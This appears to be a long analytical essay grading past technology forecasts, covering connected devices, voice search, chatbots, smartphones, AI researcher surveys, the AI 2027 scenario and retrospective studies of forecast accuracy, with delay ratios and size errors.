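Part of the problem was that firms could not tell how many of the devices they counted were ever connected. They typically added up shipments and subtracted devices that people had probably thrown away. An IHS analyst told IEEE Spectrum that perhaps only half of cars and accessories were ever connected. Self-interest probably mattered too. Janna Anderson of Elon University, who had helped survey more than 1,600 experts, found that people with something to sell were more likely to make enthusiastic predictions.

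The number of devices has continued to grow, reaching around 31 billion in 2025. IoT Business News' *State of IoT 2025* (2025) reports a forecast of 39 billion for 2030, excluding phones and computers. If that forecast holds, the world will reach 50 billion devices of all kinds in about 2031, and Cisco's delay ratio, already over 1.6, will be about 2. Cisco's forecast looks like a timing error, unlike the Windows Phone forecast.

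### Half of all searches

For years marketing articles repeated the prediction that half of all searches would be by voice by 2020. The claim began with Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese search engine Baidu. Dataconomy's *In 5 years 50% of our search queries will be on speech* reports that he told a meetup in September 2014 that in five years "50 percent of queries will be on speech or images". He thought speech and images were more natural ways to communicate than typing, and deep learning was making computers better at recognising them.

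Adviso's *No, 2020 will not be the year of voice search* traces the figure to an interview Ng gave to Fast Company magazine that month. About 10% of Baidu's searches were by voice at the time, and far fewer used images. The forecast assumed that progress would continue at the same rate. It is unclear whether "all searches" meant Baidu's or the world's, but his only data came from Baidu. Typing Chinese on a phone also takes more steps than typing English, so speaking probably saved Baidu's users more effort than it saved English speakers.

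According to the search data company SISTRIX, the analyst Mary Meeker then quoted Ng in her widely read *Internet Trends* report. The later versions had little to do with Baidu.

| Source | Version | What had changed |
|---|---|---|
| Ng, 2014 | Half of searches by speech or images in five years | |
| A tweet from November 2016, reproduced by the marketing agency Edit | Half of all searches by voice by 2020 | Images and Baidu had gone, and the credit went to the measurement firm comScore |
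| Search Engine Land, in a remark that the claim was false | Half of searches "mobile" in 2020 | Voice had become mobile |
| KommandoTech's *41 Voice Search Statistics You Need to Hear in 2026* | Half of searches by voice by 2020 | Still in the future tense, six years after the date |

Brodie Clark, who writes about search marketing, emailed comScore about the statistic. The firm replied that it had never published the statistic and named Ng as the source. KommandoTech puts the wrong version at the top of its page, though it explains further down that people often misquote the figure.

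Search Engine Land also mentions a 2019 survey by the software company Adobe, in which 48% of consumers said they used voice for general web searches. This is the share of people who used voice, not the share of searches made by voice, so it doesn't confirm the prediction. If 48% of people each made a tenth of their searches by voice, and everyone searched equally often, voice would account for under 5% of searches.

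Ng's original forecast was probably wrong as well, though search companies do not regularly publish the figures needed to score it. The size error would be 0.7 if voice and images together had stayed at about 10% of searches, and 0.4 if they had doubled to 20%. Google said in 2024 that people made nearly 20 billion searches a month with Lens, its image search tool, which is about 5% of the five trillion searches a year it reported in 2025. Voice would have to make up another 45% of searches for Ng's forecast to be true of Google even now. If the combined share is still below half, the delay ratio is over 2.4.

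The forecast of 50 billion devices changed in a similar way. IoT Business News describes the number as an early expectation for devices connected through mobile networks, of which there were 4.1 billion in 2024, but Evans's forecast covered every device on the internet. A grader who relied on the later description would find the forecast about 12 times too high instead of 2.3 times.

### Chatbots

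In the spring of 2016, Microsoft and Facebook told developers, two weeks apart, that people would soon use software by talking to it. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, thought the change could be as big as the graphical interface, the web or mobile apps, according to Redmond Magazine's *Microsoft Sends in the Bots* (2016). Microsoft's *Progress in the shift to conversational computing* (2016) said that "bots are the new apps" and that digital assistants would be "like meta apps or browsers", through which people would reach the bots.

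Nadella's timing was unlucky. ITPro's *Build 2016* (2016) noted that he spoke just after the failure of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that had begun posting abuse on Twitter within a day of its release.

Facebook based its case for bots on how people already used their phones. Mark Zuckerberg argued that nobody wanted to install a new app for every business, and that people should be able to message a business as they would a friend (Softpedia's *AI bots aren't that bad when Zuckerberg explains them to you*). Marcus (2016) reported more than 900 million monthly users and 50 million businesses on Facebook's messaging service in *Messenger Platform at F8*. SiliconANGLE's *Facebook bids to transform Messenger app into platform for post-app era* (2016) noted that businesses in China already ran bots on the messaging app WeChat.

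These were good reasons to think that people liked messaging, but much weaker evidence that anyone would rather order flowers (one of Zuckerberg's examples) by typing to a bot than by tapping pictures of bouquets. The Independent's *Facebook Messenger bots* described the vision at the time as one that "still feels a long way off".

Developers of bots in 2016 typically listed the requests a bot should handle, with sample phrases for each. The software guessed which request a message matched, then followed a script, often with buttons for the user to press. If a customer asked something the developers had not foreseen, or changed the order halfway through, the script usually broke down. Adding scripts helped only with cases the developers had thought of.

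Most of these products failed. In January 2018, Facebook closed M, an assistant that relied on human staff for difficult requests. Microsoft withdrew its assistant Cortana's phone app in 2021 and the Windows version in 2023.

Yet more than a billion people use AI assistants in 2026. These assistants run on large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text and can answer requests that developers did not specify in advance. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind most of these models, in June 2017, more than a year after the Microsoft and Facebook events. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

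Neither company said when bots would replace apps, so whether the 2016 forecast was merely early depends partly on the deadline a grader chooses. Facebook presented its plans as a ten-year roadmap, according to a transcript published by The Singju Post (2016), so April 2026 is a reasonable deadline. ChatGPT arrived after 6.6 years, which gives a delay ratio of 0.66 for the prediction that people would talk to computers in ordinary language. For a developer who built a Messenger bot and needed customers within two years, the ratio would be 3.3.

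The prediction that bots would replace apps has not come true, and its delay ratio is now just over 1. Phones still come with app stores, and the chatbot ChatGPT was itself the most downloaded free iPhone app in the United States in 2025.

Facebook also wrongly expected each business to have its own bot. Most people instead use one or two general assistants for writing, advice and information. OpenAI's researchers reported in 2025 that only about 2% of ChatGPT conversations were about products to buy. Microsoft's idea of an assistant as a kind of browser has held up better. In October 2025 OpenAI began letting other companies offer their services inside ChatGPT, which is close to what Microsoft described. It is too soon to tell whether people will give up separate apps for it.

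The companies people expected to win did not build the product that finally caught on. In 2016, Redmond Magazine listed Apple, Amazon, Google, IBM and Facebook as Microsoft's rivals. OpenAI was then four months old, and Anthropic was not founded until 2021. Still, Google's models are now among the best, and Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019.

Facebook was therefore right about the interface but wrong about the technology that would make it work, so its forecast was not merely early. More time would not have made scripted bots succeed, whereas robotaxi companies have mostly needed more time and money to improve the kind of product they promised. Microsoft's forecast was better, because Nadella said that the change would come from pairing human language with "advanced machine intelligence", and it did. Someone who believed him in 2016 and invested in language research would have done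 well, but hiring a team to write bots would probably have lost money.

### Platform forecasts that held

IDC and Gartner also forecast total smartphone sales alongside their Windows Phone forecasts, and both totals were too low. IDC expected 982 million smartphones in 2015, but manufacturers shipped about 1.43 billion, a size error of −0.16. InformationWeek's *Windows Phone To Be Second By 2015* (2011) reported that Gartner expected 1.1 billion, but Gartner (2016) counted 1.42 billion, an error of −0.11. Both firms correctly predicted that smartphone sales would grow very quickly but were badly wrong about which smartphones people would buy.

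IDC's forecasts of smartphone shipments were less accurate once most people who wanted a smartphone had one. In December 2015 it predicted that manufacturers would ship 1.86 billion smartphones in 2019, and they shipped about 1.37 billion. In the same forecast, it predicted that Android and the iPhone would together hold 97% of the market in 2019, which was nearly right. They still held 95% in the third quarter of 2026.

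Ericsson, which started the 50 billion claim, later made some of the most accurate forecasts of the decade. IEEE ComSoc's *Ericsson’s Modest 5G Traffic Forecast Miss* reproduces the company's comparison of its 2019 forecasts with the results for 2025.

| Measure for 2025 | Forecast in 2019 | Actual | Size error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly data per smartphone | 24 GB | 22 GB | 0.04 |
| Monthly mobile data traffic | 160 billion GB | 146 billion GB | 0.04 |
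| 5G subscriptions | 2.6 billion | 2.96 billion | −0.06 |
| Home and office connections over mobile networks | 160 million | 185 million | −0.06 |
| Smartphone subscriptions | 7.4 billion | 7.47 billion | 0.00 |

Ericsson chose which forecasts to compare, but at least one forecast missing from the comparison also did well. Ericsson's *5G subscriptions to top 2.6 billion by end of 2025* (2019) also predicted five billion mobile-network connections for devices such as meters and cars. IoT Analytics counted 4.1 billion in 2024, up 16% in a year, and another year of the same growth would give about 4.8 billion.

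The quantities in these forecasts changed substantially, so predicting them was not easy. The average smartphone used 7.2 GB a month in 2019, so a forecast of no change would have had a size error of −0.49. Ericsson's forecast has a skill of about 0.92 relative to that baseline. Its explanation was less accurate than its figure for data use, since Ericsson expected virtual reality to cause part of the increase.

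Ericsson's forecasts had different purposes in 2010 and 2019. In 2010, Vestberg was describing opportunities to the industry and to shareholders, more than ten years ahead. Ericsson makes the later forecasts to support its own planning, and it would lose money if it built for traffic that never came. These forecasts extend six years ahead, and Ericsson updates them twice a year.

Microsoft also met its target for cloud computing. In April 2015 Nadella set a goal of $20 billion in annualized revenue from the company's business cloud services by the fiscal year ending in June 2018. Microsoft passed it in the quarter ending in September 2017, for a delay ratio of about 0.8. This was a company target, and Microsoft decided what counted as cloud revenue, but the growth was real. Microsoft's *FY15 Q4* (2015) had put annualized cloud revenue at over $8 billion in the quarter ending in June 2015.

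Forecasts that a few large firms would dominate are harder to score because they rarely came with numbers. In May 2011 Google's chairman, Eric Schmidt, named Google, Apple, Amazon and Facebook as the "gang of four" behind the growth of consumer technology, and credited their success to platforms. All four are still among the world's largest technology companies, but Microsoft was a serious omission from his list.

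Most of the successful forecasts looked about three to six years ahead and extended growth that companies were already measuring. Buyers were replacing something they already paid for, whether an old phone or a company's own servers. Total demand did not depend on any one company, since Nokia's customers could buy from Samsung if Nokia failed.

But a forecast can succeed without all of these advantages. In 2018 IoT Analytics forecast 21.5 billion connected devices for 2025, not counting phones and computers, and its later count was only 2% lower. Many of those devices did not replace an existing product, and the forecast looked seven years ahead. In 2020 the firm raised its forecast for 2025 to 30.9 billion, citing rapid growth in China and in smart home devices, and that number was 46% too high.

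## What AI can do

Forecasters mostly expected robotaxi, headset and chatbot products too early, but they often expected advances in AI's abilities too late, especially in exams, mathematics and programming. In 2016, for example, AI researchers expected a program to match the best entrants in the Putnam, a mathematics competition for North American undergraduates, in about 2050, but one did so in 2025.

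### The 2016 survey of AI researchers

For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues wrote to all 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences in 2015. The 352 who replied, in May and June 2016, estimated when AI would reach 32 milestones, such as folding laundry or proving new theorems. A random group of at least 24 respondents considered each milestone.

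A milestone counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could reach it within a year, whether or not any laboratory tried. Some milestones are hard to score because nobody publishes proof of what a laboratory could have done. The table uses the first well-known system that arguably did the task. For games and robots, it uses the February 2023 verdicts of Levermore (2023), who scored all 32 milestones for the research group Rethink Priorities.

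| Milestone | Median forecast | What happened | Delay ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | Early 2020 | Pluribus beat professionals, July 2019 | 0.9 |
| Transcribe accented speech in noise as well as a person | Early 2024 | Whisper, September 2022 | 0.8 |
| Write a school history essay that earns high marks | Early 2026 | GPT-4, March 2023 | 0.7 |
| Write simple algorithms in Python | Mid-2024 | Codex, August 2021 | 0.6 |
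| Match the best Putnam entrants | Early 2050 | DeepSeekMath-V2, November 2025 | 0.3 |
| Do mathematical research fit for top journals | Late 2059 | OpenAI's proofs, October 2026 (doubtful) | 0.2 |
| Beat the best players at the video game *StarCraft II* | Mid-2022 | Not by February 2023 | Over 1.1 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | Early 2022 | Not by February 2023 | Over 1.2 |
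| Beat the best players at new levels of *Angry Birds* | Mid-2019 | Not by February 2023 | Over 2.2 |

The verdict on mathematical research is uncertain because the milestone required AI to think of the theorems as well as prove them. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 372 results on open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems. About 63% of the results were full solutions, and at least three were "Fields Medal level", after the best-known prize in mathematics. Each result cost very roughly $100 to $1,000 in computing. But people had chosen the problems, so a strict grader would not count the milestone as met until AI regularly poses good problems itself. Even if that took another ten years, the milestone would be met more than twenty years earlier than the researchers expected.

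In early 2023 the researchers' timing had looked good. Levermore judged that 10 of the 32 milestones had happened, and their answers had implied about 9. He gave their forecasts a Brier score of 0.21 in one version of his article, *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, and 0.19 in another. In the version with the 0.21 score, lengthening every forecast by a factor of 1.5 worsened the score to 0.27, and shortening every forecast by the same factor worsened it to 0.29.

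That average doesn't show that AI had progressed faster than the researchers expected at writing text and code, and more slowly in games and robotics. Giving every milestone a 31% chance, the share that had come true, would also have scored 0.21, although nobody could have known that share in 2016.

Levermore's scoring was somewhat harsh because he rounded probabilities down. Respondents gave the school essay a 10% chance within two years and 50% within seven, and he entered 10% for a date 5.5 years away. The lower figure happened to help their score, because he marked the essay as not yet achieved. If he had marked it as achieved, as he might have a month later when GPT-4 came out, their score would have been 0.24.

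By 2023, only the short-range forecasts could be scored. The largest errors turned out to be in the long-range ones, so a good score in 2023 was a poor guide to the rest of the list. The respondents also thought their own jobs were fairly safe. Their median estimates for when AI could do the work of an AI researcher ranged from 80 years, among those who had studied in Europe, to 124 years, among those from North America. For surgeons, the range was 31 to 46 years. Ten years later, AI was already speeding up AI research. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, and that perhaps 80% of the acceleration was due to AI.

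### How later surveys moved

Researchers barely changed their long-range forecasts for six years, then changed them sharply.

| Survey | Even chance of human-level AI by |
|---|---|
| 2012–13 | 2040 |
| 2016 | 2061 |
| 2019 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2060 |
| 2023 | 2047 |

The first survey, Müller and Bostrom's *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, asked only about AI that could work in most professions as well as a typical person. The later ones asked about every or nearly every task, so the jump from 2040 to 2061 does not mean researchers became more pessimistic. The 2019 figure comes from *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which also found that researchers had brought forward their dates for several nearer milestones. Grace and colleagues ran the last two surveys, and 2,778 researchers answered the one in 2023.

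AI researchers' predicted dates moved earlier by about 0.2 years per year from 2016 to 2022, then by 13 years over the following year. Between the last two surveys, they saw ChatGPT, a product that most of them had not expected so soon. Carmakers, by contrast, moved their dates later as the work proved harder.

These long-range dates are less precise than they look, because the answers depended heavily on the wording. In 2016, respondents gave 45 years for AI to do every task better and more cheaply than people, but 122 years for machines to be able to do every job, though the two are logically much the same. Asked for the year with an even chance of human-level AI, respondents gave a median of 40 years away, but asked for the chance within 40 years, they gave a median of only 30%. Respondents who had studied in Asia expected human-level AI in 30 years, compared with 74 for those who had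 studied in North America. Seniority and citation count made no clear difference.

### The 2022 tournament

In the summer of 2022, a few months before ChatGPT, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people to forecast AI, climate technology and threats to humanity. Some were experts in these subjects, and others were superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they assigned to four AI results that later happened.

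| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If we treat these as four yes-or-no forecasts, the superforecasters' Brier score is 0.82 and the experts' is 0.58. Both are far worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% every time. But all four results depended on how quickly language models improved, so they are closer to one independent test than to four.

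The participants were too optimistic about machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air, so they were not simply cautious about technology. The superforecasters' median forecast for 2024 was 0.32 million tonnes and the experts' was 0.60 million, but the machines captured only 0.01 million. Those are size errors of 1.5 and 1.8, as large as Goldman Sachs' error on headsets. The two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 resolved questions, so the experts' smaller error on AI does not show that they were better forecasters in general.

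The Olympiad result also surprised mathematicians, few of whom had expected AI to improve so quickly, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). The article adds that success on puzzles with known answers did not necessarily mean AI would make important progress in research, which was a reasonable doubt in July 2025. In August 2026, METR wrote in *How much has discovery accelerated?* that mathematical discovery had probably sped up but that the gain was still hard to measure.

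What AI can do soon became easier to measure. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in six months, more than from 1992 to 2025. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with the company's internal models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Even in October, specialists had not expected results of this kind. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Tim Santens wrote that he had thought one related result was "complete science fiction".

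### Brooks's next big thing

The Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) reports that Rodney Brooks predicted in 2018 that a "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027. He added that someone had already written the key paper. Large language models became famous in 2023, and the transformer paper behind them dates from June 2017. Brooks counts the prediction as correct but admits that he was lucky with the date and had no idea it would be language models.

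Whether the prediction came true depends on how "beyond deep learning" is read. Language models are deep learning systems, so on a literal reading the prediction is still unresolved, with about a year left. Most people would probably accept them as the next big thing after the image classifiers and game-playing programs of 2018. On that reading Brooks was right, though he predicted only that something important would appear within a five-year period.

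Rodney Brooks later used ChatGPT to mark his own forecast correct, but he did not recognise its significance at first. In January 2023, two months after its release, he wrote that people were "completely misjudging some new AI demo" by treating it as proof that the whole world was now different (reproduced in Slashdot's *Rodney Brooks Reviews 5-Year-Old Predictions* (2023)). He was right that one demonstration had not yet changed everything, but someone who relied on his comment would have dismissed ChatGPT.

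### Company leaders and sceptics

Several widely quoted claims about AI have now reached their dates. None of them came with resolution criteria, so the table supplies some.

| Claim | Resolution criteria | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic, March 2025: in three to six months "AI is writing 90 percent of the code" | By September 2025, AI wrote at least 90% of new code in software companies worldwide | False |
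| Sam Altman, OpenAI, January 2025: in 2025 "we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" and "materially change the output of companies" | By the end of 2025, many companies paid for AI that carried out multi-step work, and studies found that it clearly raised their output | First half true, second half not shown |
| Elon Musk, March 2024: "AI will probably be smarter than any single human next year" | By the end of 2025, one AI system matched the best human experts at every kind of work done on a computer | False |
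| Gary Marcus, cognitive scientist, November 2024: language models "have indeed reached a point of diminishing returns" | Over the next two years, the best models improved less on difficult tasks than over the previous two | False |

Amodei's forecast was much closer to the truth at his own company. In October 2025 he said that AI was writing 90% of the code at Anthropic and at some of its customers, which gives a delay ratio of about 1.2. The share was far lower elsewhere; Google, for example, said in April 2025 that AI suggestions contributed to well over 30% of its new code. Amodei's forecast was about "the code", without limiting it to Anthropic, so it is fairer to score it against code worldwide.

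The share of code that AI writes is also a poor measure of how much work it saves. If AI had taken over 90% of programmers' effort, they would have worked ten times as fast. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) says Anthropic's technical staff reported a median speed-up of about twofold in their coding. Programmers still had to decide what to build, check the results and fix mistakes. Amodei had said that people would still need to specify what they wanted.

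Because Altman said "may," his claim could hardly have been false. If we treat it as a forecast, its first half came true mostly in programming. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was earning more than $500 million a year by September 2025. Few other kinds of workers had a comparable tool, and the large survey of executives in Stanford's AI Index found very little gain in productivity. Caution like Marcus's would have served an employer better than Altman's forecast.

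In April 2024 Musk moved his deadline slightly later, saying that AI smarter than the smartest human would come "probably next year, within two years". This is also false, unless "smarter" means better at some things. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, the best models now surpass nearly all mathematicians at solving many open problems, and the business professor Ethan Mollick has described one of them, Claude Fable 5.2, as "jagged AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, and "jagged" means that the model is still much worse at some of it.

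Marcus had made a similar claim in a March 2022 essay, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. At the time, he could reasonably point out that the systems made strange mistakes and suited tasks where errors did not matter much. But within four months, the best score on the MATH benchmark rose from about 7% to 50%. His 2024 claim failed even more clearly, given the Olympiad result eight months later and the research results of 2026.

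A narrower version of the 2024 claim had some support for a while. Marcus was writing about the gains from ever-larger training runs on text, and the AI Futures Project estimated that no leading company had conducted a substantially larger run in 2025 than the one for GPT-4.5, released that February. But companies improved their models in other ways, such as training them to reason through problems at length, so the claim would have misled a reader who only wanted to know whether AI would keep improving.

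Other sceptical claims were too vague to be proved wrong. After OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, the New Yorker ran an article whose headline was a question, "What If A.I. Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?" The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted in Vox, was more specific. He said there seemed to be no easy way for models to pick up small improvements on the job as human workers do. According to Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There’s No Time* (2026), Patel has since moved his forecasts earlier and now expects superintelligence by 2030.

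### AI 2027 grades itself

In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027 and soon far exceeds human abilities. They thought 2027 was the single most likely year for this, though their median dates were somewhat later. They made numerical predictions for many of the steps along the way, and in February 2026 two of them graded the predictions for 2025.

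| Prediction | Scenario | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading AI company reaches a valuation of $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's advantage over its American rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

In the first assessment, measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which gives a delay ratio (the reciprocal of the pace) of about 1.5. After more data came in, Lifland and Kokotajlo revised the estimate to about 75% as of July 2026, for a ratio of 1.3. That is much closer to schedule than most of the dated promises about cars.

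The authors could have chosen a more flattering result but did not. If they had counted each of the 15 predictions equally, the average pace for 2025 would have been 75% of the predicted pace and the median 84%. They averaged by category instead because seven of the 15 were about computing power. They also disclosed an error in a graph published with the scenario. The length of coding tasks AI could complete had grown at 0.66 times the pace shown in that graph, but at 1.04 times the pace in the model the graph was supposed to show.

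Any estimate of pace is unstable over such a short period. The SWE-bench score was 72% when the scenario was written, and by mid-2025 it had risen only 2.5 of the predicted 13 points, about a fifth. By the end of the year it was 81%, about 70% of the way to the predicted score. In November 2026 Lifland and colleagues calculated that, if METR was right, AI was speeding up AI research by an amount the scenario had not expected for another five months. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of this below 4%. They had overestimated the pace of progress in 2025, then lengthened their forecasts and underestimated it in 2026.

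Forecasters outside the group made a similar mix of errors. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses the AI Digest survey, whose respondents expected a SWE-bench score of 88% by the end of 2025, which was slightly too high. They underestimated the leading AI companies' combined revenue by a factor of about two. People who had seen forecasters repeatedly underestimate test scores may have started to correct for it.

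In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, wrote an essay predicting events up to 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* calls it a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of what followed. Scott Alexander, who writes that blog, co-wrote *AI 2027*, so he is not an impartial judge. *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay, predicted AGI by 2027. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), by an outside grader, rates three of the essay's main predictions as on track and one as clearly wrong, and leaves four undecided. The wrong prediction was that freely available models would fall far behind.

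### Where AI still falls short

Forecasters underestimated how quickly AI would improve at tests, mathematics and writing code, but overestimated how soon it would work dependably without supervision and replace whole jobs. In the best-known forecast about jobs, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said in 2016 that "people should stop training radiologists now" because deep learning would outperform them within five years. By 2025 the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, employed 55% more radiologists than in 2016, according to the New York Times. Hinton told the newspaper that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the analysis of scans. Radiologists also advise other doctors, talk to patients and perform procedures.

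The Remote Labor Index tests paid work more directly. In October 2025, Mazeika and colleagues introduced it by giving AI agents real freelance projects in fields such as design, architecture and video. People judged whether a client would accept the result as at least as good as a professional's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects, late in the year when Altman had suggested agents might join the workforce. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for two other leading models.

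This is a very large improvement in thirteen months, and forecasters who thought such work was decades away were wrong. But a client who used the best model for every project would still get an inferior result on more than half of them, and would have to check them all to find out which.

Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, tested models on its own staff's work, including planning research and designing graphics. In October 2026 the two best models averaged 65% on its marking scheme (Hong, Burnham and Bye, *We tried to automate Epoch*, 2026). A month later Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. Yet none of the six models in that round met the standard Epoch expects of an employee on any task (Kelly Hong, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). Two reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre.

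The models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, so asking a model to check itself would not have solved these problems. GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with Fable 5.2 on Epoch's index of standard tests but scored 17 points lower on the staff tasks.

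## Which errors recur, and why

Forecasters mostly expected new products to reach customers sooner than they did, but many underestimated AI's revenue and its abilities in writing, programming and mathematics. The table shows the errors from all five fields. A delay ratio above 1 or a positive size error means the forecast was too optimistic.

| Field | Kind | Timing (delay ratio) | Size error | Direction errors |
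|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-driving cars | Capability | 5.0 | | |
| Self-driving cars | Deployment | Over 1.1 to over 4.5 for companies, 0.46 for Brooks | 0.9 to 2.9 | Lyft sold its self-driving division |
| Virtual and augmented reality | Capability | At most 1.5 | Under 0.2 | |
| Virtual and augmented reality | Deployment | | 0.3 to 1.5 | Smart glasses outsold headsets |
| Virtual and augmented reality | Revenue | | 0.7 to 1.4 | |
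| AI spending | Revenue | | −0.65 to −0.01 | Data centres took more money than software |
| Computing platforms | Deployment | 0.66 to over 2.4 | −0.25 to over 1.2 | Windows Phone shrank, and general assistants beat business bots |
| Computing platforms | Revenue | 0.8 | | |
| AI's abilities | Capability | 0.2 to 0.9 for six milestones, over 1.1 to over 2.2 for three, 1.3 for *AI 2027* | | Progress did not level off as Marcus said |
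| AI's abilities | Deployment | 1.2 at Anthropic, longer elsewhere | | The Mayo Clinic hired more radiologists |

The worst timing errors are about equally large in both directions. Musk's "complete autonomy" took five times as long as he predicted, and AI reached research-level mathematics in about a fifth of the time researchers expected, if that doubtful milestone counts. The worst overestimate of size was nearly 800-fold, while the worst underestimate was about 4.5-fold. A product that fails can fall short of its forecast by any amount, but even a very successful one needs years to exceed its forecast.

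The most accurate forecasts were about things people were already buying, such as smartphones, mobile data and cloud computing.

The table can't show how often technology forecasts fail in general, because many of these forecasts are famous for having failed. Forecasts in the same field also tend to fail together, so the five fields provide closer to five independent observations than fifty.

The *Deep Shift* survey is better evidence because its list is complete. Four of its eight "firsts" happened, but none of its thirteen thresholds for adoption or economic share was reached. If firsts and thresholds were equally likely to come true, a gap at least that wide would occur by chance about 1% of the time, or 6% if all the doubtful events count as having happened. The evidence that forecasters underestimate AI's abilities is weaker. The 2016 survey of researchers also had a complete list, but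 its largest errors all depend on one development, the progress of language models.

### What larger studies found

Researchers have checked much larger sets of forecasts, mostly from before 2000. In a study for the US Department of Defense, *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (2013), Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues checked 310. They counted a forecast as a success if the event happened early or late by no more than 30% of the forecast's horizon. That allows three years either way for a ten-year forecast, or a delay ratio between 0.7 and 1.3. None of the nine company forecasts about self-driving cars has met that standard.

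Carie Mullins, a co-author, enlarged the sample in a 2012 report. Her team read 300 documents and found 2,092 forecasts specific enough to assess, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026). They managed to check 1,055 of them.

Open Philanthropy then paid for a study of forecasts with horizons of ten years or more. That study, *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018), checked 435 forecasts from 16 documents using the same 30% rule. Only 128 were about technology. The others covered population, the economy, energy, natural resources and the environment.

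In 1967, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, a research organisation, listed 100 innovations they considered very likely by 2000. Eight experts graded the list for *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002). They gave high marks to the business use of computers and to satellite broadcasts, and low marks to human hibernation and to mining with nuclear explosives.

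Kahn and Wiener wrote that they "would probably agree with about 90-95 per cent" of the estimates behind the list of innovations. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, interprets this as 90-95 per cent confidence that each innovation would arrive. That interpretation would make them hugely overconfident, but he admits that the wording is ambiguous.

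*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) covers 81 forecasts about 2020, made mainly in the 1990s by five authors or groups, including a novelist. Ten senior US Army scientists graded them. A forecast counted as entirely true if anyone in the world had a tested prototype of the complete system, offered it for sale or used it, even experimentally.

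| Study | Forecasts checked | What counted as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fye and colleagues | 310 on technology | Event within 30% of the horizon | 38% to 39% up to ten years ahead, 14% beyond |
| Mullins, 2018 | 435 on several subjects | Event within 30% of the horizon | 35% overall, 37% for technology |
| Albright | 100 from one book | Good average grade from eight judges | 45% |
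| Kott and Perconti | 81 on military technology | A working system existed by 2020 | 76%, with partial credit |

Kott and Perconti's figure is so much higher mainly because they graded whether a capability existed and deliberately ignored how widely armies had adopted it, since adoption depends on whether there is a war. They also set no earliest date, so a system that arrived fifteen years early still counted. By their rules, Waymo's service near Phoenix in October 2020 would have made a forecast of driverless taxis by 2021 entirely true.

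Short-term forecasts were more accurate than long-term ones in both of the Defense Department studies. In the 2018 study, which had no forecasts shorter than ten years, success rates did not clearly differ by horizon: 34% at ten years, 33% at 11 to 20 years and 36% beyond that. But the 30% rule allows a two-year forecast to miss by about seven months in either direction and a thirty-year forecast by nine years, so long-term forecasts can have the same success rate as short-term ones while missing by many more years.

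Technology forecasts looking more than ten years ahead succeeded 14% of the time in one study, while those looking ten years or more ahead succeeded 37% of the time in the other. The reason for the difference is unclear, but the choice of documents probably mattered a lot. Among documents in the 2018 study with at least ten checked forecasts, success ranged from 18% for a 1964 RAND Corporation study to 68% for a NASA report on space.

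All of these studies that compared methods favoured forecasts based on measured trends. In 2018, 48% of such forecasts succeeded, against 38% from models, 30% from scenarios and 16% from expert opinion. However, 60 of the 61 expert forecasts came from the 1964 RAND study, so the comparison is largely between that one old document and several others.

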